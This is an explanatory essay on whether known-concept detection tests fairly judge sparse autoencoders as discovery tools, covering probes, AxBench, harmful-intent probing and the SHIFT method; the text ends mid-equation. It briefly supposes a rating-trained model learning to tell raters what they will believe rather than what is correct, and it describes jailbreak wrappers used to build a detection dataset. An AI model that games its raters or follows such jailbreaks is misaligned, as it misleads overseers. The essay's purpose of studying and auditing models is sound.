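# Are known-concept detection tasks a fair test of unsupervised discovery in interpretability?

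## Probes, sparse dictionaries and the two jobs they are tested on

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained AI model computes between its input and its output. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and predicts the next word. Training produces these steps, and they come without labels. A researcher can choose a concept first, such as "this text is a medical question", and look for traces of it in the numbers. Or the researcher can start from the numbers and try to sort them into concepts without a list of what to expect. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known tool for the second approach, but their best-known tests start from chosen concepts, and researchers disagree about whether that is fair.

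### Activations and linear probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses two small models whose activations hold 512 and 1,024 numbers. Researchers often look at the activation of a text's last token because it can draw on the whole text. The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret, since the same number may rise for several unrelated subjects.

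A linear probe reads one chosen concept off an activation. It is a weighted sum:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in x by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. A score above zero means the probe predicts that the concept is present. To find w and b, a researcher collects texts, labels each one 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, runs them through the model, and uses a standard procedure to fit the values that best separate the 1s from the 0s. This does not change the model. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image-recognition networks and compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points without disturbing anything.

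They also use a picture of a lion to explain what a good reading means. The raw bytes of the image file contain all the information in the picture, but a person needs the picture itself to see the lion in time to run. A layer can likewise contain a fact in a form too tangled for a weighted sum to pick out. An accurate probe therefore shows that the concept is present and easy to read, but not that the model uses it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress this gap in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 studies.

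For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no data sets for probing. In one, the question is whether a name belongs to a basketball player; in another, it is whether a headline ran on the front page. Someone had to write each question and supply the answers before anyone could train a probe.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains on activations from ordinary text, with no labels at all. It is a small separate network in two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximate copy of x, written x̂. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take this version as their starting point (with the symbols simplified):

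z = ReLU(E(x − p) + e)

x̂ = Dz + p

If x holds d numbers and z holds n, then E is a table of n × d weights and D a table of d × n weights. The lists p and e are constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts E, D, p and e together so as to shrink this quantity, averaged over a very large number of activations:

loss = ||x̂ − x||² + λ||z||₁

The term ||x̂ − x||² is the sum of the squared differences between the copy and the original. The term ||z||₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in z, and the researcher sets the constant λ to control how heavily to penalize that sum. The penalty drives most entries of z to zero, so that only a few rebuild each activation.

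Each entry of z is a latent (many papers write "feature"). Each latent has its own column in D, which is the direction the decoder adds to the copy when that latent is active, and the columns together make up the dictionary. The design rests on a guess that any one sentence involves only a few of the enormous number of concepts in a language. Cunningham and colleagues add the guess, known as superposition, that a network represents more concepts in an activation than the activation has numbers, by letting their directions overlap. Dictionaries are large for this reason. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents. Eight months later, Gao and colleagues had a dictionary of 16 million latents, trained on activations from GPT-4.

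Gao and colleagues also dropped the penalty, because it controls the number of active latents only indirectly and shrinks the active ones toward zero. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest entries of z, for a k the researcher chooses, and sets the rest to zero. This leaves ||x̂ − x||² as the main loss.

Neither version rewards a latent for matching a concept people would recognize. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size with one active latent at a time could copy every activation perfectly by giving each its own entry, yet reveal no structure. Real dictionaries copy far less accurately. When the team replaced GPT-4's activations with a 16-million-latent dictionary's copies, the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Researchers hope that sparse copying also produces latents that each respond to a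 single concept, but that has to be checked separately from training.

### Putting names to latents

The latents in a trained dictionary are numbered but have no descriptions, and nobody can interpret 16 million of them by hand. Auto-interpretation uses a language model to describe them. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score a description of every neuron in GPT-2, and researchers soon applied the procedure to SAEs.

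Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, generate and test descriptions of SAE latents in three steps. First, they run the SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active. Next, for each latent, they show a language model 40 of those passages, each 32 tokens long, with the activating words marked, and ask what the passages have in common. Finally, they give the description to a scoring model along with new passages and check whether it can pick out the ones that activate the latent. They estimate that writing the descriptions costs about $200 per million latents.

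Automatically generated descriptions vary in quality. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five from one of their dictionaries, scored by how well predictions based on each description correlate with the latent's real activity. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scores 0.55, while "Actions performed by a subject or object" scores −0.11 and so has no predictive value. A description can also be plausible but fail to identify what mainly activates the latent. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, found a latent whose first description concerned technology and troubleshooting, although it responded mainly to informal French. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat every description as a hypothesis to test on new examples and near misses.

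### One message, two methods

A toy example with invented numbers shows how differently the two methods approach the same task. A developer wants to pick out medical questions from the messages sent to a chatbot. One message reads "Can I take ibuprofen with antibiotics?", and its activation, far shorter than a real one, is x = (0.8, 0.6, 2).

To train the probe, the developer labels a thousand messages as medical questions or not. Fitting the probe gives w = (0.8, 0.6, 1) and b = −2.5. The ibuprofen message scores 0.64 + 0.36 + 2 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the probe classifies it as a medical question. A question about library opening hours, with activation (0, 0, 2), scores −0.5, and a plain statement about ibuprofen, with activation (0.8, 0.6, 0), scores −1.5. The probe correctly classifies both as not medical questions.

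The SAE instead trains on a large amount of unlabelled text. Suppose training leaves it with four latents, whose directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6, 0). Suppose also that the encoder and decoder use the same directions, the constants are zero and k is 2. For the ibuprofen message, the encoder computes 0.8, 0.6, 2 and 1, and keeps the two largest, 2 and 1. The decoder adds 2 × (0, 0, 1) to 1 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) and gets (0.8, 0.6, 2), an exact copy of the input. Auto-interpretation might then describe the third latent as "questions" and the fourth as "medicines".

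No single latent here means "medical question", so the developer has to notice that two latents together do. This is quick with four latents, but Kantamneni and colleagues used dictionaries of up to a million for a single layer, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando call knowing where to look a central bottleneck. Labels would speed up the search. Kantamneni and colleagues use them to pick out the latents whose average activity differs most between texts marked 1 and texts marked 0, then fit a probe to those latents alone. But a developer who has labels can also train an ordinary probe, and the SAE then competes with that probe at detection.

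### Concept in, concept out

In a variant of this example, users complain that the chatbot sometimes turns evasive, and nobody knows what triggers it. The developer cannot label messages for the responsible concept without knowing what it is. A probe trained to predict evasive replies might do so quite well, but it would return only a list of weights with no description attached. With a dictionary, the developer can compare which latents are active before evasive and normal replies, and read the descriptions of those that differ. If "medicines" stands out, it is a candidate trigger that the developer can test by writing new messages about medicines.

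Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), who defend SAEs as tools for discovery in *Position*, distinguish the two kinds of task by whether the concept is an input or an output. In a known-concept task, the concept is an input, which someone names, and usually labels examples of, before the method runs. Examples include detecting basketball players and steering a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. In a discovery task, the method has to produce the concept as an output. In one of their examples, the data are news headlines with the number of readers each drew, and the task is to find which concepts go with high engagement. The headlines are labeled with the outcome, but nobody has marked which ones mention protests or express surprise.

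Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand. The concept itself can be familiar. Everyone knows what surprise is, for example, but may not know that it predicts clicks. An unknown concept can also become known. Once the developer suspects medicines, it is easy to label messages for them and fit a probe.

Researchers can train a method without labels and still use labels to test it. Alain and Bengio describe probing as a way to ask whether part of a model contains information about some factor, which someone has to choose. Gao and colleagues trained their dictionaries without labels, but one of their quality checks uses 61 labelled data sets on subjects for which they expected a good dictionary to have a latent. They concede that this check relies on strong assumptions about which concepts are natural.

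### Audits and baselines

Much of the interest in discovery comes from auditing. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "auditing" more broadly, for outside checks on the safety claims and practices of whole companies. The argument about SAEs concerns the narrower kind, in which an investigator examines one model and may not know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. An auditor with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for white-box access, which includes the weights and activations and is necessary for applying a probe or an SAE. The SAE tool in AuditBench runs 50 general-purpose prompts through the model and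 collects the 50 most active latents at every token, which leaves a lot to read even after automatic filtering.

It is hard to tell whether an SAE is any good, because there is no answer key listing the concepts a language model really uses. For years SAE developers relied on proxy measures such as reconstruction error, but Kantamneni and colleagues object that a better score on these need not mean a better understanding of the model. They want SAEs tested on practical tasks against baselines, the simpler methods a sensible person would otherwise use. An SAE that finds 90% of medical questions is less impressive if an ordinary probe finds 95%. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* (2025), members of the same team recall that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*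 (2025) recommends trying simple methods first and designing new ones only when those fail.

The right baseline depends on the task. For a known concept, Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for a comparison with supervised probes that receive the same information. No one can train a probe for an unknown concept, so the baselines there are other methods that get no labels for it, such as clustering the texts or asking a language model to summarise how two sets of texts differ.

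The dispute became public in 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of how well SAEs help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. In the discussion below their post, Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, and several others argued over what such a test can establish. One reader called it unfair because SAEs are appealing as an unsupervised method that might find the concepts a model actually uses, whereas the researchers had started with a human concept and looked for it. A member of the team explained the reasoning behind the test in a separate exchange on X, which Marks copied into the discussion. SAEs were originally expected to do much more than find things nobody had thought to look for. They were supposed to break activations down completely and crisply into interpretable concepts, and a dictionary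 that did so should also be good at detecting harmful intent. Marks doubted that this follows, and thought that even a perfect dictionary might give a detector no great advantage over an ordinary probe. The underlying disagreement is about how strongly a method's results on concepts people can name count as evidence of its value for finding unnamed ones.

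## What the known-concept tests measured and who received the labels

Much of the case against sparse autoencoders (SAEs) comes from three early 2025 studies. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 113 data sets, Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, and Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench*, a benchmark of 500 concepts. In each study the researchers named the concept first and then measured how well different methods could detect it, and simple supervised methods did best. In most of the comparisons the SAE methods also used the labels, so access to labels does not explain why they did worse there.

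All three studies report an AUC (also written AUROC). A detector gives every text a score, and the AUC is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Adding SAE probes to a toolkit

Kantamneni and colleagues ran each prompt through Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and kept the last token's activation at layer 20, where ordinary probes worked best. They used SAEs with roughly 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection. For each data set, they used the labels to pick 16 or 128 latents for the SAE probe. The baselines, which used the whole activation, were an ordinary linear probe (often called a dense probe in this literature) and four other standard classifiers, including a small neural network.

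With many dictionaries and settings to choose from, some SAE probe will beat the baseline on the test examples by luck. The team therefore imagined a practitioner who already has the five baselines. For each data set, the practitioner tries every method in the toolkit, keeps the one that scores best on separate validation examples, and only then looks at the test score. The team compared the final score with and without SAE probes in the toolkit. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes early wins for SAEs on very noisy data sets, which disappeared once the team stopped picking winners by their test scores.

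With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 data sets, and the average test score fell slightly. The team had expected this, because ordinary probes do well when data are plentiful. They hoped SAE probes would help in four harder conditions. In one, they cut the training set to as few as two examples. In another, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and in a third, they flipped up to half of the training labels. In the fourth, which covered eight data sets, they trained on ordinary examples and tested on altered ones, such as prompts in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

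The toolkit comparison works for scarce and unbalanced data. Wrong labels or altered test texts make the validation examples a poor guide, so in those cases the team compared a single SAE probe directly with a dense probe. SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain at any level of scarcity, imbalance or label noise, and on altered texts they often did worse. In some settings the practitioner would have picked SAE probes for as many as 40 data sets, but these choices did not meaningfully improve results on average.

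In one of the failures on altered texts, a single latent detected whether a text contained the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test prompts into French. The latent was most active on the English phrase and completely inactive on the French one. The researchers also discarded latents whose descriptions looked irrelevant to the task, in case the probe had relied on accidental patterns in the training data. This raised the score by only 0.024, so most of the failure came from the relevant latent itself.

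Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 data sets, and the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines still used only the last token. When the team added a baseline that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, the win rate dropped to 8.7%. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also found SAE probes ahead on safety-related data sets, though against baselines that used one token. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing the whole disagreement to this difference in token use, because the studies also chose latents and trained classifiers differently. They think favourable and unfavourable results on SAE classification need not contradict each other.

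### Harmful requests in unfamiliar wrappers

Smith and colleagues focused on one safety-relevant task and on texts unlike the training data, where they thought SAEs had their best chance. They reasoned that a dense probe might well do better on familiar texts, but that accidental patterns in its training set could mislead it on unfamiliar ones. They expected a probe on a few meaningful latents to rely instead on information relevant to the task.

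Their training set mixed harmful requests with harmless instructions. To make the task harder, they wrapped some of the harmful requests in jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying, such as a role-play scenario. They also built harmless prompts that look harmful, such as one that quotes a dangerous request and asks only how many words it contains. This gave 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 examples came from different collections and used jailbreaks and disguises absent from training, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

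A dense probe on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B separated the training and validation examples perfectly and scored about 0.999 on unfamiliar kinds of examples. The best single latent could not fit the training set. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap with the dense probe, and about twenty were enough to fit the training data. These small groups of latents did almost perfectly on new examples of the familiar kind but transferred worse than the dense probe to unfamiliar ones, although the team had predicted they would transfer better.

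One possible explanation for the gap was that the Gemma Scope dictionaries had been trained on ordinary web-style text and so lacked latents for the way people talk to a chatbot. The researchers trained them further on chat conversations, but this closed only about half the gap. Adding the probe's training prompts to the chat data, without their labels, made no significant difference. The dense probe also benefited from the SAEs, because the researchers had found accidental formatting differences in the data by reading latents and removed them before comparing the methods.

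Alongside these results, the team announced that it would give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority for the time being. The probing experiment contributed to this decision, but the team writes that it would not have been enough by itself. They also cite other groups' negative results on steering models and removing knowledge from them, as well as known defects in the latents. In the discussion under the post, one team member described the few successes as niche, contrived or "just in the domain of discovery". The team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling model behaviour, which is close to the use that defenders of SAEs now emphasize.

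### AxBench and its borrowed concept list

In the third study, Wu and colleagues tested far more concepts than anyone could label by hand, so they gave a language model the name of each concept and had it write texts that express it. For the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, the model answered ordinary instructions and included the bridge in its answers. Answers without the concept served as negative examples. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples, and the test set included near misses in which a related word appears in a different sense. The training examples for one concept cost less than a cent.

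The simplest supervised method in the comparison averages the activations of the positive examples and subtracts the average of the negative ones. This gives a direction, and a text's score is how far its activations point that way. Averaged over two layers in each of two Gemma models, this difference in means reached an AUC of 0.942 and a linear probe reached 0.940. The plain SAE method detects a concept using the latent whose description is that concept, and it scored 0.695. In SAE-A, the researchers instead used the 144 training examples to find the best latent for the concept, and the score rose to 0.917.

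Wu and colleagues sampled the concept names from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts automatic descriptions of the Gemma Scope SAE latents. This appears to favour the SAEs, because the list includes only concepts for which their dictionary supposedly has a latent.

The advantage depends on the quality of the descriptions, though. Language models wrote them, mostly older ones such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and the test texts are based on the description rather than the latent's actual behaviour. When a description is wrong, the plain SAE is tested on a concept that its latent never represented, and it fails. Wu and colleagues accept that the SAE's poor score partly reflects bad descriptions, which tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract ideas. SAE-A avoids some of this problem because it can use any latent, whatever its description. It scored 0.917, compared with 0.695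 for the plain SAE, which suggests that a latent's description was often a poor guide to the best detector. This matters for anyone who plans to investigate a model by reading descriptions.

The remaining gap of 0.023 between SAE-A and the linear probe deserves less weight, because a classifier that only counts words, without looking inside the model, scored 0.914. When a language model is asked to write about the Golden Gate Bridge, the words it uses are a strong clue to the concept. AxBench is therefore a weak test of whether a method can detect concepts that are not evident from the wording. The other half of AxBench tests steering. Prompting beat every other method there and SAEs did poorly, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes this finding.

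### Where the labels went in

A test can use labels for the concept at four points: training the dictionary, choosing latents from it, fitting the detector's weights, and setting the threshold above which a score counts as a detection.

| Method | Training the dictionary | Choosing latents | Fitting weights | Setting a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE probes (Kantamneni and colleagues; Smith and colleagues) | No labels | Labels | Labels | Not needed |
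| Dense probes (same two studies) | No dictionary | No latents | Labels | Not needed |
| Plain SAE (Wu and colleagues) | No labels | Description only | None fitted | Labels, for F1 only |
| SAE-A (Wu and colleagues) | No labels | Labels | None fitted | Labels, for F1 only |
| Linear probe (Wu and colleagues) | No dictionary | No latents | Labels | Labels, for F1 only |

An AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold. Wu and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases that are detected. F1 requires a yes or no for every text, and they set each method's threshold where its F1 was highest. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same when Wu and colleagues added 3,600 texts without the concept, so that only about 1% of the texts contained it.

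In the first two studies, the SAE probes and the dense probes learned from the same labelled examples. The SAE probes used these examples both to choose latents and to weight them. They also drew on what the dictionary had learned from a large amount of unlabelled text, so any data advantage was on the SAE side.

SAE-A had the same 144 examples as its rivals, but it could only use them to pick a latent from the list, whereas a probe can use any direction. This restriction need not lower detection scores much. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) introduces a different kind of dictionary, also built without concept labels, and uses AxBench's training examples to pick one entry per concept, as SAE-A does. On layer 20 of the smaller Gemma model, this dictionary scores 0.937, compared with 0.911 for SAE-A and 0.946 for both the linear probe and the difference in means.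 A method that discovers its entries without labels can therefore come close to a supervised probe at detection, provided that labels are used to choose the entry.

The first two studies used a fairly crude rule for choosing latents. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, note that ranking latents by the raw difference in activity can favour a latent with large activations over one that separates the classes better. They add that, in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, correcting for scale helped when the probe used fewer than 32 latents and made little difference above that. A better rule might therefore improve the 16-latent probes somewhat. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could put SAE probes ahead, but ask for equal effort on the baselines.

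Labels may account for much of what SAE probes achieve. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs in which part of the network stayed frozen at random values, using labels to choose and weight five latents, as in an ordinary SAE probe. The partly random SAEs came within 3 to 8% of fully trained ones. A good SAE probe score is therefore weak evidence that training found meaningful concepts, because labels make it possible to build a decent detector even from a partly random SAE.

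The complaint about labels does hold for the plain SAE in AxBench. The SAE received only a description, so comparing its score of 0.695 with the probe's 0.940 is unfair. Its score is closer to a measure of how well detection works when someone chooses a feature by its description and trusts that description.

### Why a dense probe is hard to beat

If labels do not explain the result, something else must. The simplest candidate is information. Let C be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, with x and z standing for the activation and its latents as before. The mutual information I(C;x) measures how much knowing x reduces one's uncertainty about C. The encoder computes z from x and from nothing else, so it cannot add anything about C that x lacked:

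I(C;z) ≤ I(C;x)

This is the data-processing inequality. The two sides are equal if the encoder preserves all the information in x about the concept. It usually does not, because real SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly.

Smith and colleagues estimated how much this reduces probe performance. They trained one linear probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions of them. The second probe can draw on every active latent, so any shortfall comes from the dictionary and not from using too few latents. On new examples of the familiar kind, using the original Gemma Scope dictionary reduced AUC by only 0.002. On unfamiliar examples, it reduced AUC by 0.048, and the version with extra chat training reduced it by 0.039. The reconstructions therefore lose some information that helps the probe generalize to unfamiliar examples.

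A reader in the discussion that Marks joined went further, arguing that latents hold less information than the activation and are "basically linear", so an SAE probe can learn only a subset of what a linear probe can. If so, the SAE probe could not have beaten the linear probe on this test.

That goes too far, because the inequality limits how much information the latents hold, not how easy it is to read. For example, an activation could consist of one number, with the concept present at −1 and 1 but absent at 0. No linear probe can detect this concept, because a weighted sum plus a constant that is above zero at both −1 and 1 must also be above zero at 0. An encoder might then apply a nonlinear step to compute two latents, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). These contain no information that was not already in x, but a linear probe can now detect the concept, because the sum of the two latents minus 0.5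 is above zero at −1 and 1 and below zero at 0.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines a more realistic version of this problem, in which many concepts share an activation and their directions overlap. A linear probe may then work on the combinations of concepts it was trained on but fail on new ones. In theory, a suitable nonlinear method can still recover the concepts, as long as few are active at once. In these experiments, however, the SAEs' encoders also failed on new combinations.

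A lossy representation might still win for a second reason, which is that labelled data can be scarce. The activations of even the smaller Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so a probe trained on twenty labelled examples can separate the positives from the negatives in countless ways, many of which will fail on new texts. A probe on 16 latents has only 16 weights and a constant to fit, which leaves it fewer solutions. If the latents match real concepts, most of those solutions should also work on new texts. Researchers call this built-in preference for certain solutions an inductive bias. However, the same twenty examples must also be used to pick the 16 latents from perhaps a million, and with so few examples, many latents will differ between the classes by chance.

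Kantamneni et al. and Smith et al. tested the hypothesis that, in difficult conditions, the benefit of working with a few meaningful latents would outweigh the information lost in computing them. Neither team assumed that labels or information alone would determine the result. They chose scarce, noisy and shifted data to give SAEs a chance to show this advantage, but on average the benefit did not outweigh the loss.

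Smith and colleagues are unsure what went wrong. They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help a sparse probe. They also suggest that the dictionary may have learned the right concepts in a muddled form or missed some of them, which would be worrying for discovery too. Or it may represent accidental patterns in the data as neatly as meaningful ones, so that making a probe sparse would not favor the meaningful ones. They suspect a mixture of these causes, and are now less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Marks describes the hypothesis as a claim about classifiers rather than SAEs, namely that classifiers generalize better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts.

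Artificial data can help show whether a poor result comes from a bad dictionary or a bad hypothesis. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generated activations by adding together known directions, so the "concepts" present in each one were known exactly. A perfect dictionary would score an F1 of 1. The best SAE reached about 0.88, and linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974. The data contain no mislabelled texts or vaguely defined concepts, so at least in this setting the gap is due to the dictionary itself. It is still unclear how much of the gap on harmful intent has the same cause, because nobody knows what a perfect dictionary for Gemma would contain.

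### SAE probes in 2026

Newer SAEs have not changed the results much. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) report a design that beats earlier SAEs on SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, when a probe may use only a limited number of latents. Their gains on the 113 data sets are marginal, although they write that improved SAEs, including theirs, have answered the objections of Kantamneni and colleagues. They also note that supervised techniques still outperform SAEs on benchmarks such as AxBench, and say they are not trying to close that gap.

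The 113 data sets are now part of SAEBench. On a Gemma Scope SAE for the smaller Gemma model, probes average 76% accuracy across the data sets when they use one latent and 80% when they use five. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the suite's measures and found the one based on these data sets the most dependable. Its score barely changes when the test is repeated on the same SAE with different random seeds, whereas two of the other measures can fall as an SAE trains for longer. But it does not reliably distinguish close variants of one design. Still, developers' most dependable measure of whether a new SAE is better than the last is now a known-concept task, whatever they hope to use the SAE for.

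The main challenge to the 2025 results has come from people who apply SAEs commercially. In *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, a report on finding personal information in text, the interpretability company Goodfire argues that recent evaluations may underestimate SAEs because they used mostly well-defined tasks, clean labels and test data much like the training data. This is a fair description of AxBench's training data. It fits the other two studies less well, because Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels and both teams tested on altered or unfamiliar texts. However, those changes were artificial, and a company's real data may differ from its training data in ways that none of the studies imitated.

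Dense probes may need fewer labels than one would expect. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained several kinds of probe, some on activations and some on SAE latents, with one to ten positive examples, to match the situation of a developer who has caught a model misbehaving only a few times but has many records of normal behaviour. Compared with training on equal numbers of each class, adding the abundant negative examples raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 at detecting spam and 0.055 at detecting dishonest answers. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is an easy concept for a modern model and that success there does not guarantee success with new and complex kinds of misbehaviour. The method also requires someone to have already recognized at least one example of the behaviour.

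## The unfairness objection, premise by premise

Peng and colleagues base their defence of SAEs on the fact that nobody can train a probe for a concept before recognizing it. They first circulated this defence in June 2025, a few months after the negative results, and presented it at ICML in 2026. They object to the pessimism about SAEs that followed those results, but do not dispute the results themselves.

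### The argument and its reach

Applied to auditing, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An auditor starts without knowing which concept matters.
2. Known-concept tasks supply the concept at the start.
3. A supervised probe needs the concept, with labelled examples, before anyone can train it.
4. An SAE does not, because its dictionary offers a list of candidate concepts to search.
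5. So a probe's win on known-concept tasks is weak evidence about which method is better at discovery.

The claim about known-concept tasks holds by definition. An auditor's question can be more open. Peng and colleagues, for example, would rather ask which features of a job application affect a language model's hiring decision. Earlier research on language models in hiring measured the effect of demographic details that the researchers had picked beforehand.

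They also explain why a dictionary that detects a concept badly could still be good for discovering it. In discovery, a latent only has to suggest the concept. The investigator can then label the texts for that concept directly and check whether it predicts the outcome, without using the latent again. Suppose a "medicines" latent responds to only 60% of messages about medicines. It may still be nearly as useful as a perfect detector for suggesting why a chatbot turns evasive, because the developer can find the other messages by other means. This check protects against wrong suggestions but not against omissions, since a concept without a latent never gets checked.

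The argument defends SAEs against one kind of negative evidence but provides no evidence in their favour. Peng and colleagues take that from separate experiments, such as one on news headlines. They also don't treat the distinction between the two kinds of task as absolute. They accept that SAEs may yet do well on known concepts, and cite newer work where SAEs are competitive with baselines, especially when cost is taken into account.

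### Four things an auditor might know

An auditor may start with or without a name for the problem. In between are cases where the auditor has a name but no useful data, or where the right concept is familiar but nobody has thought of it. The table lists four cases and the methods that can work in each.

| What the auditor has | Example | Supervised probe | SAE | Other options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
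| A name and labelled examples | Harmful intent | Works, and usually does best | Works, usually a little less well | Asking a language model to judge each text |
| A name, but no data that separate the concept from another | Profession, when every nurse in the data is a woman | Learns a mixture of the two | A person can remove the latents for the unwanted concept | Deleting telltale words, if there are any |
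| No name, though the concept is familiar | An accidental pattern in a data set | Nobody can train one for it, but a probe for something else may expose it | Latents can suggest it | Clustering, or asking a language model how two sets of texts differ |
| No name, and no human word for the concept | A model's own version of "harmful" | Works only with labels taken from the model's behaviour | May have a latent, with a misleading description | Clustering, with the same trouble over descriptions |

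### A concept with a name and labels

A company that runs a chatbot knows before any audit that it wants to catch harmful requests. It can also name deception, flattery and leaks of personal information, and collect examples of them. In such cases the auditor already knows the concept, so the negative results apply directly. Neel Nanda, who co-authored the Google DeepMind test of harmful intent, argued in the exchange on X that if usefulness is to justify SAEs, they should help with tasks that people care about. Detecting harmful intent is one of those tasks, and SAEs' failure at it counts against them because linear probes can do it.

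Peng and colleagues anticipate this reply in a section on alternative views, where they describe a researcher who believes that the most important problems involve known concepts and so sees no reason to give SAEs more attention. They answer with a list of open questions from several fields, such as which information from court hearings judges use when they decide on bail. The list is good evidence that discovery has many uses, but Peng and colleagues do not estimate how often auditors need discovery rather than detection.

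A concept's name is often enough to get labels, since a language model can cheaply write training examples from it, as in AxBench. An auditor who suspects that a model flatters its users could have a probe for flattery the same day, even if nobody had labelled an example before. Probes do need labels, but the usual obstacle to building one is that nobody has thought of the concept.

### A concept that the data cannot separate

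Labels do not help separate two concepts that always occur together in the available data. If every nurse in a training set is a woman and every professor is a man, a classifier can get every example right by learning gender alone. The auditor may know that profession is the concept of interest and still have no examples that distinguish it from gender.

In the discussion below the DeepMind post, Marks guessed that about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering problems that nobody anticipated, and suspected that the DeepMind researchers would put the figure near 100%. Marks placed most of the value in overseeing how a model reaches its outputs when no data isolate the process of interest. The 35% is one researcher's rough judgement, but Marks defends interpretability against the negative results and places most of its benefit outside the kind of task that Peng and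 colleagues emphasize.

In one of Marks's examples, people train a model by rating its answers. The model might learn to give the answer it represents as correct, or the answer that the rater will think is correct. These are the same whenever the rater is right, so examples from questions that raters can judge reliably cannot show which one the model has learned to give. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) mentions a more ordinary cause, which is that examples of different classes may come from different sources. If all the scans of sick patients came from one hospital and all the scans of healthy patients from another, a classifier could learn to recognize the hospital.

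Sparse Feature Circuits proposes SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a method in which a person reads the latents that a classifier relies on and removes the irrelevant ones. The paper tests SHIFT on two sets drawn from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's job and gender. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses. The balanced set contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The task is to build a classifier for profession from the ambiguous set alone, which is then scored on the balanced set.

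First, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of each of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the very small Pythia-70M, as the model read the ambiguous biographies. The resulting classifiers mostly predicted gender. On the balanced set, the Pythia version predicted gender with 87.4% accuracy and profession with only 61.9%.

Next, they looked for the latents behind these predictions, using SAEs attached at many points in the model. For a biography x with the correct label y, let C(y|x) be the probability that the classifier gives to that label, and let m(x) = −log C(y|x), which is larger when the classifier does worse. The effect of a latent a is

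effect(a) = m(x with a set to 0) − m(x)

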